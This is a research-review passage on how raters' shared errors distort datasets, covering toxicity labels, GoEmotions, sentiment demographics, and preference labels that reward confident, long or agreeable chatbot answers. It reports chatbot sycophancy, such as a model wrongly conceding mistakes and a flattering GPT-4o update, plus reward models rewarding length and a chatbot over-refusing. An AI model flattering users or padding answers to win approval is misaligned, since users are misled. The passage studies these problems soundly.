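When one group of raters makes an error more often than another, the error's effect on a dataset depends on how many raters come from each group. Suppose 60% of one group would call a harmless post offensive, but only 30% of another group would. If four fifths of the raters in a pool come from the first group, 54% of the pool would call the post offensive, and the majority of a random panel of five would do so 57% of the time. If four fifths come from the second group, those figures fall to 36% and 25%. With panels of 101, the majority would call the post offensive about 79% of the time in the first pool and less than 1% of the time in the second.

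Adding raters from the same pool therefore makes the first dataset worse and the second better. Filters that remove raters for disagreeing with the majority can also remove the few who understand the posts.

The attitude studies support this account well for anti-Black posts, since a pool with many raters who hold racist beliefs would probably miss more of these posts. The evidence is weaker for AAE. In the study with 641 raters, group differences were small, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect. About 83 of the raters were Black, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Even so, it gives little reason to think that recruiting more Black raters would solve the problem by itself.

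This may be because race is a poor guide to whether someone knows the dialect. Many Black Americans do not speak AAE, and none of the seven scales measured familiarity with it. A pool of raters can be diverse in race and politics and still include few people who know how AAE speakers use a word. If almost everyone in the pool misreads the dialect, comparing demographic groups will not reveal the error.

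The raters in these studies gave their own opinions, and a developer who averages their ratings into one toxicity score may not consider whose opinions they are. In the study of 571 posts, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores with ratings from different groups. For AAE posts, the scores agreed significantly more with the ratings of people who believed more strongly in one correct English than with those of other raters. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them, though this difference was only borderline significant.

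### Current moderation systems

Alphabet is retiring Perspective API, and platforms are turning to language models that take a written moderation policy as input. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four such moderation systems and four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the community concerned had judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory.

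Overall, the systems' chance-corrected agreement with the community majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance and the best reached 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs as harmful.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The community raters judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group, and WildGuard was built to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. Some systems report only whether a post is harmful, and Chance and Chang counted a "harmful" label as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. The audit gives only limited evidence about how newer models treat AAE, because it covers slurs rather than the dialect's grammar, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024.

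In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, including two recent moderation models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at separating harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. They argue that judging messages by their vocabulary causes both false alarms and missed abuse. Making a system less sensitive to reduce false alarms for one dialect can therefore leave speakers of that dialect with less protection.

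Chance and Chang's test of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, shows this trade-off. They revised its policy to state that reclaimed language is not a violation, much as Sap and colleagues had told workers that certain words were harmless. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model had become more lenient rather than better at telling the two apart, although the larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that it made some distinction.

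## GoEmotions: American Reddit comments rated by a pool from India

If Americans can misread a dialect of their own country, raters abroad may misread American slang and jokes. This is a concern for the dataset in *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), which contains 58,009 English comments from Reddit, a website of discussion forums called subreddits. The 82 raters were all native English speakers from India.

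Raters had to choose which emotions a comment's writer expressed from a list of 27, such as gratitude, annoyance and grief, or choose Neutral. They could choose more than one emotion, and had a definition and a few examples for each. They saw each comment without its author, its subreddit or the rest of the conversation. Three raters labelled each comment, and two more joined if no two of the first three shared a label.

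The team defended the choice of pool in a footnote by citing a finding that Indian and US English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions. But that finding came from a study of tone of voice, and a listener can hear anger in a voice without knowing any slang. The team also listed the raters' nationality among the dataset's possible sources of bias.

### What 94% agreement means

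For 94% of the comments, at least two raters chose the same label. In *GoEmotions*, a post on Google's research blog, Alon and Ko (2021) call this high agreement and say the team's analysis shows that the labels are reliable.

Agreement required only two of up to five raters to choose the same label. If five raters each picked one label at random, choosing Neutral 26% of the time (its share of all labels) and each emotion equally often, at least two would still share a label on 54% of comments. The real raters agreed much more often than that, but three or more shared a label on only 31% of comments. Vincent Warmerdam, a programmer who has written several critiques of the dataset, found in *Agree not to Disagree* that all raters chose exactly the same labels for 13.6% of comments.

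To reduce noise before training their models, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen. This removes isolated mistakes but keeps any mistake that two raters share. It can also remove the right answer if only one rater understood the comment.

### How raters reach the same wrong label

In 2022, Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, asked its own raters to check 1,000 random comments from the dataset and reported strong errors in 308 of them. Allowing for sampling error, this implies a rate of about 28% to 34% across the whole dataset, by the same raters' standard.

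One of the comments, "Jesus wept", had the label "sadness". The phrase is a Bible verse that some English speakers use as an exclamation of exasperation. Raters who do not know this use have only the word "wept" to suggest the writer's emotion, so they will independently make the same mistake of choosing sadness.

The long list of emotions makes such a mistake more likely to be the most common label. Suppose that 40% of the pool does not know the idiom and chooses sadness, while the other 60% understands it but splits evenly between annoyance, disappointment and surprise. The chance that at least two of three raters choose sadness is 35%, compared with 10% for each of the other labels. With a large panel, sadness would almost always be the most common label, even though most of the pool understood the comment.

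Another comment, "But muh narrative! Orange man caused this!!!!!", had the label Neutral. "Orange man" is a nickname for Donald Trump, and "muh" is a mocking way to write "my", so the writer was probably making fun of people who blame Trump for everything. Surge AI suspects that the raters didn't know either expression.

In this case, the instructions could have led confused raters to agree, because raters were supposed to choose Neutral if they weren't certain that a comment expressed any emotion. One rater may not know who "orange man" is, another may miss the mockery in "muh", and a third may want to see the rest of the conversation, but all three will choose Neutral. The label therefore covers both "the writer shows no emotion" and "I can't tell". The form had a separate box for hard-to-label comments, but raters marked only 1.6% of comments this way. The list of emotions also has no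 entry for contempt or mockery, so raters who understood the comment might have disagreed about which label came closest.

### Culture, context or carelessness

Surge AI blames the errors largely on the raters' unfamiliarity with American culture and on the missing context. The company has an interest in this conclusion, because its post advertises its own workforce of American raters who use Reddit heavily. The post also calls the original raters "non-fluent", although they were native English speakers.

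Surge AI's raters saw the original label and judged whether it was reasonable. As with ImageNet's form, this may have led them to accept plausible but wrong labels, which would make 308 an underestimate. But raters who know they are checking a competitor's work may also look harder for faults. The company does not report how many people judged each comment, how often they agreed, or whether it checked only labels that at least two of the original raters had chosen. Some of the 308 could therefore be one rater's mistake rather than a shared error.

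The most serious gap is that no American pool labelled the same comments for comparison, without seeing the existing labels. If Surge AI's raters would also have rejected 25% of an American pool's labels, the original raters' country would explain little of the 30.8% rejection rate.

Some of the published examples have nothing to do with American culture. One comment that calls two children "repulsive" is labeled "approval", and Surge AI's only explanation is poor work. Another, whose writer wished that her mother had protected her from a cruel grandmother, is labeled "optimism". The rater may have based that label on the word "wished" alone. Other examples would puzzle Americans too. "His traps hide the fucking sun" came from a bodybuilding subreddit, where "traps" are the trapezius muscles of the upper back. Without the subreddit or the photograph that the comment replied to, few people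 would see that it was about the size of a man's muscles.

To separate these causes, which predict different patterns of errors, researchers would need raters from both India and the US to label the same comments without seeing earlier labels. Within each country, they would randomly assign raters to see the comments either alone or with their subreddit and conversation. They would also need comments from Indian forums, because American raters might be more careful, better paid or more used to Reddit.

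| Main cause | American comments | Indian comments | When raters see the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar culture | Indian raters make more errors | American raters make more errors | The gap between countries largely remains |
| Missing context | Both pools make many errors | Both pools make many errors | Errors fall in both pools |
| Carelessness in one pool | That pool makes more errors | That pool makes more errors | The gap largely remains |

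The causes can also interact. A subreddit's name might help an outsider understand a slang word, so showing it could help the unfamiliar pool most. To count errors, researchers could compare the ratings with the writers' own reports of what they had felt, or with the ratings of a panel that knows the forum and has read the whole conversation.

### A search for labels that contradict the words

Warmerdam found bad labels in GoEmotions before Surge AI did, using a method that needs no new raters. In *Bad Labels* (2021), he trained a model to predict whether a comment had a particular label, such as "love". He kept the model simple so that it would learn broad patterns instead of memorising individual comments. He then took the comments where the model's prediction differed from the dataset's answer, sorted them by how little probability the model gave that answer, and read the top 20 for each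 emotion he tried.

One comment that began "love love love this" lacked the label "love". "Thanks. Nice input as always" lacked the label "gratitude", and "Weird game lol" was labeled "love". Warmerdam does not claim an error rate, because he read only the most suspicious comments. Some of the missing labels are defensible. A rater could reasonably label praise for someone's art as admiration and leave out love, because the instructions said to choose only emotions that the writer clearly expressed.

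These examples confirm that the dataset contains plain mistakes, but they do little to support Surge AI's explanation, because recognising thanks requires no knowledge of American culture. The method is also poor at finding errors that most raters share, because it works best on labels that break the dataset's patterns. If raters regularly mistook cheerful swearing for anger, the model would learn to do the same and would not flag those comments.

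In his later post, Warmerdam blames the raters' disagreements on missing context, unfamiliar slang and too long a list of emotions. The three most active raters all labeled the same 6,820 comments and gave identical labels to only about 45% of them. He also doubts that a 50-year-old can always follow a 20-year-old's slang on Reddit. If he is right, age could cause shared errors even within one country.

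### Raters' age and gender

In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* (2022), Ding, You and colleagues tested whether US raters' backgrounds affect their labels. They took 500 short clips of people talking to camera from an existing dataset and presented each in four forms: text, sound, silent video and the full clip. They recruited 1,034 raters through Prolific and kept the ratings of 886. Each rater scored 30 randomly chosen items from −3 (highly negative) to 3 (highly positive), which gave about 15 ratings per item. As in GoEmotions, raters had to judge the speaker's attitude rather than report their own.

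Older raters gave slightly more positive scores, by an average of 0.0045 points per year of age, so two raters 40 years apart would differ by about 0.18 points on a scale that spans six. The effect of gender was 0.066 points, with a standard error of 0.032. These shifts are too small to matter for a clip that is clearly positive or negative, but they could change the label of one near the middle.

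The team then tested how much the choice of raters could change a model's measured accuracy. They searched for the mixes of ages and genders whose ratings were closest to and furthest from the dataset's original labels. The table shows how accurately MulT, a model trained on the original labels, classified clips as positive or negative when judged against different groups' ratings.

| Raters who set the correct answers | MulT's accuracy |
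|---|---|
| Mix closest to the original labels | 77.8% |
| Mix weighted to match the US population | 77.0% |
| Aged under 30 | 75.6% |
| Aged 30 or over | 77.2% |
| Women | 76.8% |
| Everyone except women | 73.2% |
| Mix least close to the original labels | 72.9% |

The 4.9-point difference between the two extreme mixes is a worst case, because the team chose the mixes to be as far apart as possible. Splitting raters at age 30 changed accuracy by only 1.6 points, or at most eight clips. Splitting them by gender had a larger effect, but part of it may be noise. Women supplied about 73% of the ratings, so an average clip had about 11 ratings from women and four from everyone else. An average of four ratings is less stable than one of 11, so a model will match it less often even if both groups see the clips the same way.

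Age can also affect sentiment analysis through the text itself. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), Díaz, Johnson and colleagues took 121 sentences about ageing from a blog community of older adults, replaced "old" with "young", and ran both versions through 15 sentiment-analysis tools. Sentences with "young" were 66% more likely to score as positive rather than neutral. The study's regression suggests that this gap came mostly from tools built on word lists and nearly disappeared for tools trained on example texts (1.66 × 0.59 ≈ 0.98). The study did not compare older and younger raters.

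A classifier that the team trained on over a million tweets gave sentences with "young" an average 58.7% probability of being positive, compared with 52.0% for the same sentences with "old". When the team removed the 13,781 training tweets that contained either word, the gap fell from 6.7 percentage points to 0.6. A program had labelled the tweets by their emoticons, so the bias came from how people write about age rather than from how raters of different ages read them. Díaz and colleagues also doubt that recruiting older raters would necessarily solve the problem, since older people can absorb negative views of ageing too.

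### Raters' country

Ding and colleagues could not test the effect of country because all their raters lived in the US. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared raters in the US, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India. They wrote 400 questions of the form "How would you feel if …?", translated them before anyone labelled them, and had native speakers check the translations. At least five raters in each country answered each question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the team took the majority answer.

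The majority answers of any two countries matched on 29% to 55% of the questions. Germany and India matched least often, and India's answers differed most from those of the other countries. For example, when asked about not tipping a waiter, the majority in the US, Mexico, Ethiopia and India chose guilt, while the majority in Germany and the United Arab Emirates chose neutral.

These large differences do not show that Indian raters misread Americans. Belay and colleagues asked people about their own feelings, so no country's answers are wrong. A German who would feel nothing after leaving no tip can still recognise guilt in an American's comment about it. Raters make this kind of error only when they judge the writer's feelings by how they themselves would react, and Belay and colleagues did not test how often that happens.

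The study also probably exaggerates ordinary differences between countries, because the team looked for situations likely to provoke different emotions. It had only one panel per country, so it cannot show how often two panels from the same country would disagree.

*GlobalMood* (2025), a study of the emotions people hear in music, does include that comparison. For six common words with direct translations in most of its five languages, such as "sad", "calm" and "fun", the average correlation between ratings was 0.43 to 0.48 within countries and 0.39 to 0.52 between them. Most of the words showed little sign of differing between countries, although "happy" differed considerably. Reading Reddit comments may depend more on where a rater grew up, because a listener can hear that a melody is sad without knowing any idioms or who "orange man" is.

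## Preference labels that reward confidence, length and agreement

Preference raters answer a much broader question than raters who label the emotions in a comment. Preference raters read a request and two chatbot answers and pick the better one, or score the overall quality of a single answer.

Developers use these labels to train chatbots and to rank them. For training, they first build a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and fit it so that the answers raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. For ranking, they give each chatbot one score based on which comparisons it won. Both uses commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry model:

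log(P / (1 − P)) = s_A − s_B

P is the probability that people prefer A to B, and s_A and s_B are their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is even. If A scores 1 point higher, people prefer A about 73% of the time.

A preference label doesn't record why the rater preferred an answer. Readers notice an answer's tone at once, but checking its facts means searching for sources and comparing them. Raters who skip that work have to judge by visible features, such as how confident, long or agreeable the answer is. Since they all see the same features, they can all favour the same wrong answer.

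### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well overall scores reflect specific errors. It used 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest.

One group of raters marked each text for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, refusals of reasonable requests, repetition, and inconsistency (misstating something in the request). A different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Each text received four ratings of each kind.

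The researchers then used a regression to predict the overall scores from the marked errors. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. Six of the ten error types had some effect, and the other four were too rare to tell whether they did.

This result doesn't show whether the second group missed factual errors or noticed them and didn't mind. The low weight may also be partly an artefact, because the first group missed many factual errors, and unreliable marks make errors look less important than they are.

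A check with mismatched answers showed that raters had trouble judging one quality at a time. Some raters saw an answer that the same model had written for a different request. They correctly marked such answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more likely to contradict themselves, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since raters scored the mismatched answer below the other answer on screen more than 97% of the time. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and let it influence every later judgement. Another possibility for summaries is that raters used the article as their source and could not confirm the facts in a summary of a different article. That would not explain the extra contradictions, which a rater can find without any source.

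In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the answers. Five models wrote 1,500 texts, some with no special instruction and others with an instruction, hidden from raters, to sound assertive or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true rates. The table leaves out refusals because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

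| Version | Factual errors found by raters | Factual errors found by researchers | Inconsistencies found by raters | Inconsistencies found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

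In the first three rows, the raters' order is the reverse of the researchers'. Raters found the fewest factual errors in the assertive texts and the most in the cautious ones. The researchers found the fewest in the cautious texts, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. In the assertive texts, raters marked about one factual error for every eleven expected from the researchers' rate. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors raters reported.

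The researchers' error rates are imprecise because they seem to come from only about 50 to 60 texts per version. The percentages are consistent with 14 factual errors among 57 assertive texts and 6 among 48 cautious ones. The true rate for assertive texts could be anywhere from about 15% to 37%, so it is not certain that they contained more errors than the cautious texts. But even 15% is far above the 2.2% that raters reported. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

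Raters may have missed so much because they spent little time on each pair of texts. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they had to read both texts and check each for several types of error, which left little time to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, as the instructions asked.

Voting doesn't fix this, since the raters' figures in the table already use the most common answer among four people. A majority will usually miss an error that each rater has less than a 50% chance of noticing, as with the rule violations that raters missed in company reports. But if five independent raters each have a 30% chance of noticing an error, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will. A dataset builder who has someone investigate every fact that any rater flags would therefore catch many errors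 that a vote would discard, but would also have to follow up some false alarms.

Texts that seemed more assertive also got higher overall scores. A third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" the texts were, and their ratings correlated with quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may sound more assertive. Part of the correlation is probably harmless, because the question also covered persuasiveness, which is a merit in a product description.

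Meta's Llama 2 sounded more assertive than the other four models at the same level of quality. It was also the one whose developers had relied most directly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers treat this as only preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness more than quality, because the models also differed in other ways.

### How a slight preference for length grows in training

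Length is harder to judge than a factual mistake, because a longer answer may well be more informative. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when a reward model learns from labels that favour longer answers. Of its three datasets, only WebGPT, which contains 19,600 comparisons of long answers to questions, had labels from human raters asked to compare answers. The other two took their labels from upvotes on a technical forum and from an automatic procedure.

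The raters slightly preferred longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of the WebGPT labels. The reward model's scores were much more strongly tied to length, with a correlation of 0.72 across different answers to the same question. After the chatbot was trained on that reward, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared those from before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the increase remained for WebGPT, compared with 27% for the automatically labelled dataset and 53% for the technical forum, where answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

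They also replaced the learned reward with one that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the version trained on length alone beat the original chatbot in 56% of comparisons, and the version trained on the learned reward beat it in 58%.

The judges in these comparisons were language models imitating human raters, so the result doesn't show what people would prefer. Nor does it show that the judges simply favoured length. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Answers from the version trained on length were shorter, at 118 tokens, so that training must have changed something else as well.

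Length seems to have been easier for the reward model to learn than anything else in the labels. Most of its predictions had low confidence, and those with high confidence usually favoured the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons from WebGPT until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Part of that fall may be due to the smaller training set.

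These were small models from 2023, and the exact figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. The study still shows how a preference too weak to notice in any single label can become the main thing a reward model rewards.

### Adjusting Chatbot Arena for style

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. The voters are users rather than paid raters, but their votes are preference labels, and developers follow the resulting ranking closely. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group behind the site, tried to separate style from substance by adding four features to the Bradley–Terry model: answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text.

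log(P / (1 − P)) = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The β values are the chatbots' scores after the adjustment. Each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, z is the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum, before a final rescaling. A 20-token gap therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

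The estimated effect was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for each of the others. If two chatbots are equally good and their answers match in formatting, a length difference of one unit on the rescaled measure gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. This effect on a single vote is modest, but the chatbots near the top were close together, so it moved several of them many places in the ranking.

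| Chatbot | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length had the largest coefficient, but adjusting for formatting alone changed the positions of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus more than adjusting for length alone did. This can happen because chatbots that write long answers often also use more formatting. When the regression leaves out length, the formatting coefficients include some of its effect, and the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111.

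Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary published at the time, gives a similar explanation based on reading individual comparisons. It describes GPT-4o-mini's tendency to use lists and line breaks, and adds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. The style adjustment doesn't cover refusals, so it would not have removed that disadvantage.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A chatbot that works through a maths problem step by step will write a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right, so the regression may wrongly attribute some of its wins to length and lower the chatbot's score for being careful. A randomised trial that showed voters the same content at different lengths would avoid this problem, and LMSYS said it hoped to run one.

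The ranks in the table are from August 2024, and newer models have long since replaced the chatbots. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the adjustment to the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, after the site's researchers noticed that newer models wrote more emotionally.

### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy in chatbots is the tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one of the five, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

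To see whether preference labels encouraged this behaviour, the team took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the workers' choices.

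Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Its effect was still small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. A language model labeled the answers for these features, but together the features predicted 71.3% of choices on comparisons not used to fit the regression, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data.

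A second experiment tested whether raters could tell a correction from a persuasive falsehood. For each of 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues generated one answer that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and another that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer convincing, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers then chose between the two answers without internet access.

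The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The misconception wasn't their own, so they had no personal reason to enjoy being agreed with. Their mistakes therefore show how persuasive writing can mislead someone who cannot check it, which is closer to the finding about assertive answers than to preferring flattery.

The team tested the same choice on the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had been trained partly on human preferences. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

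### Newer measurements of agreement

These chatbots date from 2023. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta studied the question again in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They point out that agreeing with a user is often right, because the user's claim may be true, so they had a language model judge both how far an answer supported a claim and whether the claim deserved support. The model's judgments matched human majority labels on 275 of 299 examples.

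The team applied it to three datasets: Anthropic's, with labels from crowd workers; Chatbot Arena, with votes from users; and Community Alignment, which came from raters in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more supportive of two answers than the less supportive one.

| Type of claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
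|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, raters only weakly preferred supportive answers, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference came from cases where support was appropriate. These findings count against the simple explanation that raters like flattery and chatbots learn it from them.

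The row for invalid moral claims is more worrying, but only for one dataset. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured answers that supported a user who was in the wrong. Anthropic's crowd workers favoured them only slightly, and Community Alignment raters tended to favour answers that did not support the user. One explanation is that Arena voters judge replies to their own claims, so they have a personal interest in hearing that they are right. But the questions differed between datasets, and the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so voters may have chosen the more supportive model because it was better in other ways.

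A chatbot can also become more agreeable without raters' influence. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They also trained a small model against grading rules that a language model had written from values such as supportiveness and empathy. This raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with rules that downplayed those values. A chatbot's flattery is therefore weak evidence that the people who labelled its training data were biased.

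The best-known case of a flattering chatbot illustrates the difference between users and paid raters. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too eager to please. The company said the following month that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

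That account attributes part of the problem to feedback from users and doesn't blame paid raters. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its evaluations and trials with users looked good. The case shows how approval can mislead a developer, but it isn't evidence that paid raters share errors.

### Searching a dataset for biased labels

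Sharma and colleagues found a general tendency in Anthropic's data but did not identify the labels responsible. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to identify such labels using influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on a chosen set of test examples would change if one training label counted slightly more.

I(d) = −∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

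Here d is one labelled comparison, ℓ(d) is the reward model's error on it and L(V) is its total error on the test set V. ∇ is the direction of parameter change that increases an error fastest, and H describes how the training error curves around the fitted parameters. A positive result means giving the label more weight would make the model do worse on V. Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so the team used an approximation.

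The choice of V determines which bias the method finds. To look for a bias towards length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and short. For a bias towards flattery, they used 171 in which the preferred answer was helpful and did not flatter. A label that makes the model worse on the first set has probably made it favour length.

They first tested the method on 15,000 comparisons after reversing some labels to favour longer or more flattering answers. The reversed labels should have higher influence scores than the untouched ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one reversed and one untouched label, this happened 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with at most about 62% for the other scoring methods. These figures depend on artificial errors, which may be easier to find than real ones.

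From the original labels, the team then took the 100 most suspicious comparisons for each bias, along with 100 random ones, and had four people choose the more helpful and honest answer in each. Two of the four were study authors, but all four worked without seeing the original labels, and the answers appeared in shuffled order.

| Comparisons | New choice contradicted the label | New choice matched it | Tie |
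|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected length bias | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random, length experiment | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Suspected flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, flattery experiment | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The method found labels that other people disagreed with, more so for length than for flattery. The 47% covers only the most suspicious labels, so it is not an estimate for the whole dataset. The random samples give a better idea of the overall rate, but they differ by 20 percentage points, more than chance would normally produce. The two experiments used different training sets, so their samples may not be comparable. The safest comparison is between suspected and random labels within each experiment.

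In one of the flagged comparisons, a user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The original rater chose a long answer about using an app called Car2Go to get a jump-start, which would not open the door, over a much shorter one that suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. It is harder to say that the original rater made a mistake in a comparison flagged for flattery, where a user says they checked online and the chatbot was right about which of two banks is older. The preferred answer thanks the user warmly for doing the research, and the rejected one asks whether there is anything else to help with.

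Correcting labels in this way can also go too far. In the dataset with artificially reversed labels, the team flipped the most suspicious labels and retrained the reward model. When they flipped 1.5 times as many labels as they had originally reversed, accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on comparisons where the shorter answer was better, but fell from 45% to 38% on those where the longer answer was better. A developer who searches only for labels that favour long answers could end up with a reward model that undervalues such answers.

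### When a preference is a mistake

Many people do want a fuller or friendlier answer, and a label that records this preference correctly is not an error, so some of the evidence does not show that raters made mistakes. Chatbot Arena's results do not show that voters were wrong to like long, well-formatted answers. The ranking misleads only readers who take it to measure accuracy, and the adjusted ranking could mislead them too. The slight preference for length in WebGPT may also be reasonable, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. Their finding about training holds either way, because a chatbot that earns a higher reward almost entirely by writing more has not improved much in other respects.

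The objection does not apply to the results on factual errors. Hosking and colleagues asked the same raters how happy they would be with each answer, but these results come from a separate question about whether the answer contained a factual error. Raters missed more errors when the answer was worded confidently. The objection also does not apply to the test with mismatched answers, because whether a text contradicts itself, like whether it contains a factual error, is not a matter of taste.

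The relabelling of Anthropic's data falls in between. Four people may disagree with an earlier label only because their tastes differ, and that is probably what happened with the answer about the two banks. But the same people disagreed with the suspected labels far more often than with randomly chosen ones, and Min and colleagues report that the preferred answers flagged for length often contained false information. A liking for detailed answers also doesn't make a jump-start useful to someone locked out of a car.

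Even a sincere preference can depend on a false belief. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters gave each answer an overall score by imagining how happy they would be with it if they were the chatbot's user. A user can be happy with a confident answer until they act on it and find that it was wrong. A rater with three minutes and no sources can only report how the answer seemed when they read it.

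Asking raters to mark errors before they give an overall score may help. In that experiment, the scores of raters who did this followed the marked errors more closely, in almost every category, than the scores of the group that judged quality alone. This can't help with an error that nobody notices, so a developer who cares about accuracy would still need to pay some raters to check the facts, and keep their answers separate from the labels for tone and length.

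## Partisan judgements in crowd fact-checking

The raters who missed factual errors in confident chatbot answers had little reason to want those answers to be true, but people who check political claims often have a reason to prefer one verdict. Party loyalty can make one side too quick to believe a claim and the other too quick to reject it.

Partisanship pushes supporters of opposing parties in opposite directions, unlike a misleading form or an unfamiliar idiom, which pushes most raters the same way. Errors are therefore correlated within each party and opposed between parties, so the result of a vote depends on the make-up of the pool of raters, as it does with the toxicity ratings.

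### Birdwatch and the other side's notes

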